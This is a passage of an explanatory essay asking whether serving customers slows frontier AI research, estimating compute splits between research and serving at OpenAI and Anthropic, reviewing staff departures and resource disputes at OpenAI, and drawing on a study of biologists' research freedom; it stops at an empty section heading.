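# Does product focus slow the growth of frontier AI capability?

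## What does the claim say, and compared with what?

A frontier lab is an organisation that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest current capability. The best-known ones, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies or parts of companies. They sell chatbots, coding assistants and access to their models for other firms' software. Selling these products takes chips, staff and management time that research also needs. Some people argue that product work therefore holds back the technology, and that a government-run lab with no customers would reach superhuman AI sooner. The opposing argument is that customers, and the investors they attract, pay for frontier research, which costs billions of dollars a year.

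Much of the disagreement comes from the two sides imagining different alternatives to the present arrangement.

### How a frontier lab works

Training a model means adjusting its weights, which are billions of internal numbers, until the model does well at predicting text or solving set tasks. This takes thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks or months. The chips and the time on them are called compute, which analysts often count in H100s, Nvidia chips from 2022. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, on between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for three to five and a half months.

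A final training run is the run that produces a released model. Outsiders hear about this run, but it is a small part of the work. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) describes what a lab does first. It runs experiments at several scales, generates synthetic data (material that existing models write for new ones to learn from), tests which ideas are worth a large run, and trains models it never releases. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took about a tenth of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. For MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers, the shares were about 23% and 12%. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so they account for a smaller share of the computation than of the spending. Research compute includes experiments, data generation and all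 training, including final runs.

Inference is running a trained model to produce output. Serving is inference for customers and free users, as distinct from the plenty of inference labs do for their own purposes, such as writing synthetic data. The research share is the fraction of a lab's compute that is research compute. For OpenAI, which has around a billion users, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a roughly even split between research and inference in 2025, and a larger research share in 2024.

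A lab's staff are harder to divide between research and products than its chips are. Researchers propose experiments, some engineers keep the clusters running, others build apps, and a sales force sells them, but the same few executives make decisions about all of this work. Product focus is the degree to which customers and release schedules determine how a lab uses its compute and staff, and it can change considerably within one lab. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison in July 2024, recalled that OpenAI took six months to release an iPhone app for ChatGPT and eight months to release an Android one. By July 2024, he thought OpenAI and Anthropic were turning from research labs into something more like product companies. A year later, market pressure was probably affecting training as well. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute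 than GPT-4.5* attributes OpenAI's choice not to spend more time and compute on GPT-5 largely to competitive pressure.

### The argument in five premises

Put in full, the case for a faster public lab needs all of these:

1. Customers and free users take up compute, staff and attention.
2. If the lab dropped its products, those resources would move to research.
3. The lab's total resources would not fall by as much as research stood to gain.
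4. Products give research little in return, apart from money.
5. A public lab, meaning a frontier lab that a government owns or directs and that does not depend on sales, would in fact be free of such demands and would aim at capability.

Hardly anyone disputes that serving customers uses resources, though how much is an open question. It is less clear that those resources would shift to improving frontier capability if companies focused less on products. Salespeople would not become researchers, and chips spread across several data centres cannot easily be combined for one large training run. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, makes the point about chips using OpenAI, which in 2024 rented from at least three providers and probably had only one cluster connected well enough for its largest run. Chips that had served customers could still run experiments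 or generate data, which is where most research compute goes anyway.

The premise covers everything products give back except revenue: usage data, failures that only real users find, and the discipline of making a model cheap to run. The LessWrong forum question *Why is OpenAI releasing products like Sora and Atlas?* shows how hard it can be to classify a product. Its author asks why OpenAI spends staff, compute and management focus on a social video app and a web browser when it could race toward more powerful AI. The author concedes that the video app at least involves a new model, which might teach OpenAI something about capabilities.

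The premise about governments has the least support. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, observed that no national government was publicly known to operate a frontier effort toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across intellectual work generally. So there is no track record, only proposals with different aims. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project and dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) sketches a US national project that speeds up its own development and aims at systems far smarter than human experts, though it adds that having fewer developers might also make a later halt easier. Either project would fit the premise.

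Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, propose nearly the opposite. Their public lab would try to be useful to society and would not pursue AGI, which they call a fanciful and antisocial goal. It would limit training according to public cost and benefit, and a utility with ratepayers would run the data centres, much as towns run waterworks. Such a lab would have customers, perhaps more than OpenAI has now, but it would also be instructed to train less. Knowing that a lab is publicly owned therefore tells us very little about what it would do.

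The five premises come from different authors, and no published work appears to combine them and apply them to a public lab. The best-known advocate of the premises about freed resources is Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, a start-up with no product. He was talking about private companies when he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that inference, sales staff and product features leave rival labs with much less for research than their budgets suggest.

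People who want a government project mostly want it for reasons other than speed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, predicted in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that the leading labs would merge and Congress would appropriate trillions for chips and power, arguing that a start-up cannot defend itself against all-out espionage. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) also bases its case for deeper government involvement on spying and sabotage. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy group, did claim that public AI would bolster innovation, citing the record of federal research programmes. Glenn Lockwood, in notes on *The National Security Case for Public AI*, found this claim too broad to assess and asked for a fuller argument that government involvement would make the industry move faster. His request is fair, and the fuller argument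 would need roughly the five premises.

### Three comparisons

In the same-budget comparison, OpenAI shuts down ChatGPT but keeps all its chips and money. If its compute had been split evenly between research and serving users, research compute would double, provided OpenAI actually moved the serving chips to research. The comparison is useful for measuring how much compute serving users takes from research, but hardly any lab faces this choice, because a lab's funding is tied to its products.

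In the lost-revenue comparison, the lab gives up its products, the income from them, and some of the investment that income attracted. This is the position of a research-first lab, one that forgoes products, defers them or treats them as secondary. Transformer's *Ilya Sutskever is betting on very cheap superintelligence* pointed out that a lab without revenue needs someone else to cover all its costs, at a time when people in the industry were discussing single clusters priced at $100 billion.

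Whether dropping products gives a lab more research compute depends on how much total compute it can still afford afterwards. If everything left goes to research, research compute grows only if the lab keeps a larger fraction of its total compute than research used before. If research and serving each took half, the lab has to keep more than half of its compute. If serving took a third, it has to keep more than two thirds.

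That condition may become stricter over time. AI 2027 estimated that 33% of a leading lab's compute went to outside users in 2024, and projected that this share would fall to 13% by the end of 2027 as the lab used its models more for its own research. It calls these figures a best guess, and the even split at OpenAI in 2025 was well above the 30% projected for that year. If the share does fall to 13%, a commercial lab that dropped its customers at the end of 2027 would gain at most about 15% more compute for other uses, and would end up with less than before if it lost more than 13% of its total compute as a result.

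The public-lab comparison changes nearly everything at once. A legislature sets the budget, civil-service rules may govern pay, and most proposals add consolidation, which means merging a country's or an alliance's frontier development into one project. In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimate that consolidation alone would put the growth of training compute about a year ahead of schedule, and that spending on the scale of the Apollo programme would put it about two years ahead. These gains come from pooling chips and adding money. Berg and Ho do not separately estimate the effect of having no customers, and a government could in principle pool the chips and keep selling products.

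So a figure from one comparison does not apply to another. For example, OpenAI uses half of its compute for serving. This is good evidence about the same-budget case, but it is weak evidence about what OpenAI could afford without income and irrelevant to what Congress would appropriate.

### A head start or a faster pace

Moving chips from serving to research gives a lab a one-time increase in research compute. If a lab goes from using half its chips for research to using all of them, its research compute doubles, but after that it grows only as fast as the lab's total compute.

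If total compute multiplies by *g* each year, a one-off *k*-fold gain equals log *k* / log *g* years of ordinary growth. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, and at that pace a doubling equals six months of growth. It also estimates that the training compute of frontier language models in general has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, at which pace a doubling equals about five months. The lab without products is therefore half a year ahead of its commercial twin in compute, and it keeps that lead for as long as both grow at the same rate.

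The dispute over revenue is about whether they would. Suppose the commercial lab keeps quadrupling its compute every year, while the lab without products only triples its own because it has less revenue to show investors. The lab without products starts with twice the research compute, but it loses that lead after about two years and five months and then falls further behind. If it only doubled its compute each year, it would lose the lead after one year. These growth rates are invented, but they show that the answer can depend on when the labs are compared. Someone who expects superhuman AI within two years and someone who expects it in fifteen could agree on all the numbers and still disagree about whether product focus slows progress.

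Doubling a lab's chips does not double its good ideas, and the same researchers may not know what to do with the extra compute. But earlier research can also speed up later research. Labs keep improving algorithmic efficiency, which means reducing the compute needed to reach a given capability, and a better method makes all later compute go further. AI research automation, the use of AI models to do the work of AI researchers and engineers, could add to this effect. A lab that gets good automated researchers a few months before its rivals might use them to progress faster and widen its lead.

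### Capability, and who gets to use it

Capability growth is the rate at which the best models improve on hard tasks, whether or not anyone outside the lab can use them. It is separate from the spread of AI to users, which happens mainly through products. A lab with no customers could raise capability quickly while most people kept using older systems or none. An article in Lawfare objects to a Manhattan Project for AI partly because, in its view, American leadership has to come from a wide range of uses across society. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) similarly expects a single project to have little incentive to sell its best systems. Even if both are right, a public lab could still raise capability faster.

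Researchers measure capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Any one benchmark is useful for only a few years, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI maintains, therefore combines many benchmarks on a single scale. It uses a statistical model to estimate an ability level for each AI model and a difficulty level for each benchmark, chosen so that the gap between the two predicts the scores as well as possible. Two models can then be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks, and the growth of frontier capability is the yearly increase in the highest ability level.

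The index works best for commercial labs, which have good reason to let outsiders test what they sell. A secret government project might never appear on it. A company that holds back its best model for six months appears to make no progress during that time. A lab's lead, meaning how far ahead it is in time of its nearest rival, can therefore be longer or shorter than it appears from the published scores, depending on which of the two is holding back more.

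## How much computing power do customers take from research?

Customers and free users take roughly a quarter to a half of the compute at OpenAI and Anthropic, the two frontier labs with usable figures. Their share rose sharply at OpenAI between 2024 and 2025, and fell at Anthropic between early 2025 and early 2026. These figures measure spending, which is a reasonable guide to how the labs divide chip time because an hour on a given chip costs the same whatever it is used for.

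### OpenAI and Anthropic

The OpenAI figures for 2024 come from documents the company gave investors that September, so the last quarter is a projection. Journalists who saw the documents reported $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute, a cost that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, which would put actual research compute spending for 2024 at $2 billion, and research and training together at $5 billion. On that assumption, inference took 26% of the total. The assumption has little effect on the result, since the share would be 31% with one year and 23% with three.

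By 2025, OpenAI was splitting its compute spending roughly evenly between research and serving customers. It reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute that year, about $8 billion of it on research, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Spending on research compute rose by about 60% from 2024, while spending on serving more than quadrupled and accounted for about two thirds of the total increase. Research still got much more computing power, because newer chips do more work per dollar. Applying the yearly spending splits to Epoch AI's year-end chip counts implies that research compute roughly tripled, to around 900,000 H100 equivalents. If OpenAI had kept its 2024 split on the same chips, research would have had nearly 50% more computing power than it did.

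These figures leave out the computers on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own products and cloud customers. Epoch AI thinks this capacity may be as large as a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. Counting it would raise the 2025 serving share to as much as 60%, but OpenAI did not pay for or control these chips, so it could not have given them to its researchers.

Anthropic's prospectus, published in October 2026, is better evidence than leaked documents. A prospectus is the document that a company must issue before it sells shares to the public. In *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the computing news site Tom's Hardware used the prospectus to work out how Anthropic splits its computing power between research and customers.

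| Anthropic's compute spending | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (51%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |

The table makes it fairly clear why these are upper and lower limits, though the article does not explain it. Anthropic reports its total compute bill and, separately, its cost of revenue, which is what it costs to provide the product to paying customers. Cost of revenue usually includes some expenses besides compute, such as customer support and payment fees, so treating all of it as compute gives the most that Anthropic can have spent on compute for paying customers. Tom's Hardware subtracts that amount and its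 highest estimate for free access from the total bill, which leaves the least that Anthropic can have spent on its own work.

The 27% covers only paying customers, and including free users raises the share for serving to as much as 34%. The 66% includes all of Anthropic's own use of Claude. If a salesperson at Anthropic asks Claude to draft an email, that use is counted in the same category as a training run, so the share for research in the strict sense could be below 66%.

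An earlier estimate for Anthropic is based on projections that The Information reported in December 2025. From these, Epoch AI estimated that the company would spend $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, a serving share of 40%. Epoch AI derived the inference figure indirectly, by taking a reported profit margin of 40% on $4.5 billion of revenue and assuming that the rest went on inference. The estimate has held up well. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by an investment research firm, puts the company's compute bill for the first nine months of 2025 at $4.38 billion. To reach the estimated total of $6.8 billion, Anthropic would have had to spend about $2.4 billion in the fourth quarter, which is believable after about $2.05 billion in the third. The prospectus is still the better source, because investors can sue a company that misstates its accounts there,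 and the press figures were projections that Anthropic itself called optimistic.

In the year to mid-2026, Anthropic's spending on its own work grew about fivefold, while its spending on serving paying customers grew only 2.3-fold, even though revenue from those customers grew 14-fold. At OpenAI, spending on serving users grew faster than spending on its own work in the previous year. The difference may be partly because many of OpenAI's users pay nothing, while Anthropic sells mainly to businesses. Commercial success does not consistently raise or lower the share of a lab's spending that goes to research.

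### Google, Meta and SpaceXAI

Google DeepMind does not publish how much of its computing power goes to research, and estimates vary widely. Epoch AI puts DeepMind's total at 1.58 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, with a range from 1 million to 2.5 million. Google's spending on shared AI research is weak evidence that about 1 million of these, a little over 60%, went to research. But the chip-industry analysts SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training and research took about 40% of all Google's computing capacity. Epoch AI thinks DeepMind as a whole used about 46%. If both are right, training and research took nearly 90% of DeepMind's computing power.

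Serving models is only one of the ways business competes with research for chips at companies like these. Alphabet's chief financial officer said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025. Some of that ran Google's own Gemini models for businesses, and some went to outside customers, including Anthropic, a rival of DeepMind. Meta uses AI chips to choose which posts and ads people see on its social networks. Epoch AI roughly guesses that this took half of Meta's AI compute in 2025, and says the frontier lab's share could be anywhere from a third to four fifths. SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, has started renting part of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

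A DeepMind or Meta researcher who wants more chips has to compete with many other uses of the company's chips besides chatbots. That competition happens before the lab gets its allocation, so the lab's own split between research and serving doesn't include it.

### Where research compute goes

Denain and Wu put final training runs at 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, but these figures are not all equally reliable.

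MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research compute bills when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026: $141 million and $216 million, each for a period of twelve months. They did not disclose the cost of their final runs, so Denain and Wu had to estimate it from the models themselves. They started with the number of arithmetic operations that went into training each model and converted it into money:

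cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's top speed that a training run achieves. Denain and Wu assumed 15% to 35% for the main stage of training, and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. For example, a run of 3 × 10²⁴ operations on the chips they assumed, at 25% utilisation, would need about 3.4 million chip-hours and cost $6.7 million at $2 an hour. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values from these ranges to see how much the result varied. They also matched each spending period to the models released a quarter later, because labs pay for a model some months before releasing it.

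MiniMax's figure is the least reliable because one video model, Hailuo 02, makes up about 40% of the company's estimated training cost, and the estimate for that model ranges from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, but this is too low because the total still includes the experiments behind them. The assumptions also differ for reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for its successes. The main text assumes a utilisation of 5% to 20%, while the appendix assumes 1% to 10%, which would make that stage about three times as expensive.

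The OpenAI figure looks safer. Epoch AI estimated the cost of GPT-4.5, the largest model in the sample, directly from the number of chips, the length of the run and the rental price. The lowest values for all three give about $130 million, and the highest give about $1.2 billion. Even $1.2 billion is less than a quarter of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute.

In 2024 OpenAI spent about $500 million on final training runs, $1.8 billion on inference and $4.5 billion on all its other research. It could have paid for a final run twice as large by cutting other experiments, without taking chips away from ChatGPT.

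A lab that is behind can skip some of those experiments by copying what worked for the leaders. Denain and Wu suggest this as a reason for MiniMax's higher share, but Z.ai was also behind, and its share is close to OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to show whether the explanation is right.

### How many months a lab would gain

Suppose that Anthropic stopped serving customers and free users, kept all its chips and gave them to research. Its own work would go from at least 66% of its compute to 100%, so it would grow at most 1.51 times (1 ÷ 0.66). If compute quadruples every year, that equals log 1.51 ÷ log 4, or 0.3 years of ordinary growth: just over three and a half months. The same calculation for the other splits gives these one-off gains:

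| | Research share | Largest rise in research compute | Months gained if compute grows fourfold a year | Months gained if it only doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 74% | 1.36 times | 2.7 | 5.3 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 50% | 2 times | 6 | 12 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | at least 51% | 1.96 times | 5.8 | 11.7 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least 66% | 1.51 times | 3.6 | 7.1 |

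The table counts all of Anthropic's internal use as research. If a tenth of the company's compute went to office work such as drafting emails, research would have 56% and could rise to 90% without customers. That would be 1.6 times as much, worth about four months, so the result is not very sensitive to this assumption.

The estimate is more sensitive to the growth rate. The fourfold figure is based on OpenAI's disclosures of its electrical power, which tripled each year while its chips did more computing per watt. When Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's compute from its cloud spending, it got nearly the same number for the end of 2025 but a higher one for the end of 2024. By this estimate, compute grew only about 3.2-fold during 2025. At that rate, a lab with an even split would gain seven months. Anthropic's compute bill for the first nine months of 2026 was 4.3 times the bill for the same months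 of 2025, according to Sacra. That fits the fourfold assumption, but some of the increase came from higher prices.

Growth at this pace may not last. OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power has been growing faster than the world's supply of AI chips because they have been taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues that they may hold a much larger share within a few years, and that their growth would then depend more on how many chips the industry can make. If growth slows, the one-off gain becomes more valuable, because waiting for the same amount of compute would take longer.

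Six months of compute growth is also less than six months of progress, because labs normally improve their methods as well as adding chips. If better methods accounted for half of all progress, doubling compute alone would put a lab about three months ahead. The extra compute would also allow more experiments, which could increase that lead, but the size of the increase can't be determined from a company's accounts.

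### Can serving chips do research?

All of this assumes premise 2, that chips would move to research if the lab dropped its products. The accounts offer some support for this. Anthropic says it runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", as Tom's Hardware reports. It does so with an unusual mixture of Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and processors from Nvidia and AMD. *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026), a UA.News summary of a Fortune article, reports that the company wrote its own software to distribute work among them. A company that can already move jobs between four kinds of chip could probably use its serving chips for research.

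Much research also uses the same kind of computation as serving customers. Generating synthetic data is inference, and reinforcement learning is largely inference too, because the model has to attempt each task before training can reward it. Chips that work well for serving customers should work well for both.

However, many businesses use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and Epoch AI points out that Anthropic may not be able to move the compute behind these services to research, even though Anthropic pays for it. Epoch AI estimates the amount of this compute from the $360 million that Anthropic reportedly paid the three companies in 2025 as their share of the revenue. If they kept 20% to 40% of what customers paid, sales through them totaled roughly $1 billion, and the compute behind those sales was about a tenth of Anthropic's total. Without that tenth, research's share of compute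 in 2026 could grow from 66% to only 90%, or 1.36 times, and the gain would drop from three and a half months to under three.

Long contracts make it easier to move chips from customers to research in the short run. Anthropic has promised Amazon and Google minimum payments whether it uses the chips or not, and it generally cannot cancel unless the supplier breaks the agreement. If Anthropic suddenly lost its customers, its researchers could still use most of the chips for as long as it could pay for them. Under a large deal with SpaceXAI, however, either side can leave on 90 days' notice after an initial period that ends in early 2027.

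Labs may also be able to run research on the chips that serve customers when demand is low. People use chatbots and coding assistants less at night, so a lab with enough chips for its busiest hour must have idle chips at other times. It could use them for experiments that can be delayed. There seem to be no public figures on how much idle time there is or how labs use it. If Anthropic's shared pool already works this way, some of the chips that serve customers during the day run research at night, and the research share already includes those hours. Dropping customers would then free only the daytime hours.

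Anthropic states in its prospectus that "customer demand exceeds available compute", so customers and researchers do compete for chips. When Anthropic gives a chip to a researcher, there is usually a customer who would have paid for it. But Anthropic could have sold more compute than it did in the first half of 2026, and chose to keep about two thirds for its own work, so customer demand went unmet more than it displaced research. Tom's Hardware notes that the shortage held down Anthropic's spending on serving, so the serving share may rise again when more chips arrive.

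Anthropic may already be buying compute that it would not buy for research alone. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent $9.9 billion on compute, more than in the whole first half of the year. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026), it used short-term commitments to get $5 billion of capacity, at much higher prices than it pays under its long contracts. Anthropic buys this kind of capacity when demand exceeds what it already has. Some of this capacity may well run experiments, since all the compute goes into one pool. But a lab without customers would have much less reason to pay those prices, and would probably not renew a good part of this capacity when the commitments ended.

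## Do products draw researchers and attention away?

Several people who have worked at OpenAI say products draw researchers and attention away, but nobody has measured by how much. A company's accounts show roughly how it uses its chips, but not how its researchers spend their time. The evidence on staff comes from interviews, leaked memos and executives who have an interest in defending their company. It is also more about the kind of research OpenAI does than the amount.

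Products could slow research in three ways. First, a lab can assign researchers to product features. Wang Ruochen, who worked on OpenAI's base models, also led the development of ChatGPT's voice feature and demonstrated it at the launch of GPT-5, according to 凤凰网's *华人研究员接连离职、GPT-6.2口碑失守* (2026), a Chinese news report on his departure. Second, leaders can spend time on launches that they might otherwise spend deciding which research to back. Third, the research agenda can narrow to whatever improves the next release. This last effect is the hardest to see from outside, because nobody changes jobs and the chips still count as research compute.

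The launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 is the most hectic example of the first route. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman recalled that every system broke under the demand, including the login page. OpenAI's researchers had faster code for running models than the public service used, and a group of staff "swarmed" on moving it to the service.

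Moving researchers from product work back to research helps less if the lab is short of chips. Suppose a fifth of a lab's researchers work on product features. Moving them all to research would increase the research staff by 25%, but each researcher would have a fifth less compute unless the lab also freed some chips. Brockman described OpenAI as "so compute bottlenecked" that it had to drop projects, so a 25% larger research staff there would probably increase research output by less than 25%.

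### The code red

On 1 December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" over ChatGPT in a memo to staff. Google had recently released Gemini 3, a strong rival model, three years after declaring its own code red over ChatGPT (Goldman, Fortune, 2025). Altman reportedly called for a "surge" to improve the chatbot and told staff to delay other work (Bloomberg, *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In*, 2025). He reportedly wanted faster, more reliable and more personal answers (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly declares ‘code red’*, 2025). The memo also set up daily calls and encouraged employees to switch projects temporarily, according to Invezz (2025).

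The work that OpenAI is known to have postponed was mostly other products, so this isn't a clear case of a product pulling people away from research. Invezz lists advertising, agents for shopping and health, and a personal assistant called Pulse. Fortune (2025) described several of the delayed projects as major sources of revenue that OpenAI was counting on to break even by 2030. The company put off that income to improve its main product. Some researchers may well have left long-term projects to help, but no published account gives their number or the length of time they stayed away.

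### The dispute over long-term research

Two months later, the Financial Times found more direct evidence in a report that The Irish Times ran as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). Ten current and former employees said that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. Researchers there apply to top executives for computing "credits", and people close to the company said that those not working on language models often got none, or too few to test their ideas properly. Video and image generation teams felt neglected, and one former senior employee described feeling like a "second-class citizen".

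The report linked three named departures to this change, but only one of those who left had worked on making models more capable. Andrea Vallone, who led research on model policy, was responsible for protecting the mental health of users who became attached to ChatGPT, a task that people familiar with her exit called "impossible". Tom Cunningham, an economist, suggested that the company was favouring promotional work over impartial research. These reasons for leaving have little to do with how fast capability grows.

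Jerry Tworek's case is more relevant. He led OpenAI's work on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and left in January 2026 after seven years. He wanted to study continuous learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data without losing what it already knows. People close to him said that the leadership rejected his requests for compute and staff, leading to a stand-off with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. But people familiar with the dispute said that Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought the existing design of language models was more promising. Pachocki may have been right, and the same dispute could have happened at a lab with no customers, which would also have had to decide whose experiments got the chips.

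Tworek also blames several things besides products. In a podcast interview summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*, he said that all the major labs were refining the same technology. He thinks risk-taking is discouraged by competition to have the best model, by rigid team boundaries, and by very high salaries, which make researchers afraid of losing their jobs. His own career is a partial counterexample, because OpenAI released o1, the reasoning model he had helped to create, in 2024, while ChatGPT was growing quickly. According to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*, he has since founded a lab to develop learning methods beyond those in current use, and his complaint will look much stronger if they work.

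OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, rejected the employees' description. He told the Financial Times that long-term, foundational research "continues to account for the majority of our compute and investment", and that hundreds of projects looked beyond any single product. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate of a roughly even split between all research and serving in 2025. Chen may have meant the majority of research compute, or the split may have changed by early 2026. He may also count most work on language models as long-term research. In that case he and the employees could both be right, because OpenAI could spend billions on the future of language models while refusing credits for nearly everything else.

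Executives had been worrying about the problem for some time. In a June 2025 memo quoted in IQ.wiki's *Mark Chen*, Chen warned staff against getting "too caught up in the cadence of regular product launches". That September, in the investment firm a16z's podcast *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching* (2025), he and Pachocki discussed how to protect fundamental research inside a product company.

All of this is testimony from two sides that each have a stake in the dispute. People who lose an argument over resources tend to think the decision was wrong, and executives need to reassure investors. Ten sources make it believable that OpenAI turned down many requests for unusual research. Their accounts can't establish how many of those ideas would have worked, or what the chips achieved on the projects that received them.

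### Closing Sora

OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora, its video app, after about six months. Downloads had fallen 45% by January, and the app used a lot of compute, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). The closure ended a planned $1 billion investment from Disney. The week before the announcement, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, had told employees that the company was pausing "side quests" to focus on coding and business use, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026).

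Sora's closure is a small test of whether resources return to research when a product ends. This seems to have happened with staff, since OpenAI said that Sora's research team would continue its work on simulating the physical world, now with the aim of improving robots. It is less clear whether it happened with chips. Heath (2026), in *Why OpenAI killed Sora*, reported that OpenAI needed them for its coding agent, Codex, and for its business products. Altman, quoted in Boing Boing's *OpenAI pulls plug on Sora after realizing it built a money incinerator*, gave a partly different reason, saying that the company had to concentrate its compute and product capacity on a "next generation of automated researchers and companies". A coding agent can serve both purposes, but some of the chips very likely went from one product to another.

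On the same day, Altman handed oversight of safety to Chen, the head of research, and oversight of security to Brockman, so that he could spend more time raising capital and securing data centres. This gave Chen an additional duty, but product launches were not the cause. A lab without customers would also need someone to fund and secure its compute.

When Stratechery's interviewer asked Brockman whether ChatGPT's success had been a distraction, he conceded there was "some truth" to the criticism that OpenAI had been late to agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. He also said that people who use a chatbot in place of a search engine may not benefit directly from a more intelligent model. If he is right, the effect of product focus depends on the product. A programmer notices when a model can fix a harder bug, so a lab that sells coding agents has customers who want much the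 same thing as its researchers. Although Tworek has criticized the big labs, he was impressed by what Anthropic had done with coding models, using less compute and a smaller team.

Senior staff continued to leave OpenAI after the change of direction. 智东西's *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026), a Chinese trade report, counted at least 11 departures between April and July 2026 and said OpenAI had cut back or closed exploratory projects in video, hardware and science. But the departures are poor evidence of lost research, because many of those who left ran parts of the business. Simo was one of them, and she left for health reasons. Another, Barret Zoph, ran enterprise sales when he left in June, according to Fortune (2026).

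### Biologists with more freedom

Biology offers better evidence on whether short-term demands narrow research. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compares two ways of funding American life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private non-profit organisation, appoints scientists for about five years and lets them change projects freely. The institute's first review is lenient, and it gives anyone it drops two more years of funding. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder, typically gives three- to five-year grants for a specific project with defined results, and often refuses to renew a grant if the project fails.

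The final sample had 69 Hughes investigators, appointed between 1993 and 1995, and 348 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but depended on ordinary grants. Hughes chose its investigators for their promise, so a simple comparison would have overstated the programme's effect. Azoulay and colleagues therefore gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled Hughes investigators before the appointments, and compared how much each group's output changed.

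| Effect of a Hughes appointment | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| All papers | +39% |
| Papers among the 5% most cited | +55% |
| Papers among the 1% most cited | +97% |
| Papers that did worse than the scientist's least-cited earlier work | +35% |

If Hughes had merely picked better scientists, they should have had more successes and fewer failures. Instead they had more successes and more failures, which suggests that they took bigger risks. They also moved further from their earlier topics. The authors acknowledge that a selection committee might have spotted people who were about to branch out anyway.

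The study is less encouraging for a lab that wants quick results, because the two groups published at about the same rate for three years and the Hughes scientists pulled ahead only after four or five. The Hughes scientists also had more money, and Azoulay and colleagues note that this group didn't publish more papers per dollar. That comparison counts ordinary papers and breakthroughs alike, so it may understate the value of the freedom, but it's still unclear how much of the gain came from the extra money.

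People who must show results soon will probably try fewer strange ideas in AI too, but the size of the effect probably doesn't carry over. A Hughes investigator typically runs a group of 10 to 25 people, and if the group wastes three years, other groups can carry on as before. In a frontier lab, a large experiment uses chips that other researchers wanted. A lab could give every researcher a small allowance of compute to use freely, but it couldn't let each of them test a new kind of model at full scale. Even without products, someone would have to choose which ideas to test at that scale, and would sometimes choose wrongly. A programme that takes five years to pay off is also no use to someone who expects superhuman AI within two years.

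The study also suggests that a public lab might not be free from short-term demands. Both groups were academics with no product to sell, and the more restrictive funding came from the government. Azoulay and colleagues note that the NIH works under political constraints that a private foundation can ignore, and that funding specific projects may be easier to defend to Congress. A public lab that had to justify each project to legislators might become as cautious as a company preparing its next release.

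### What products do for researchers

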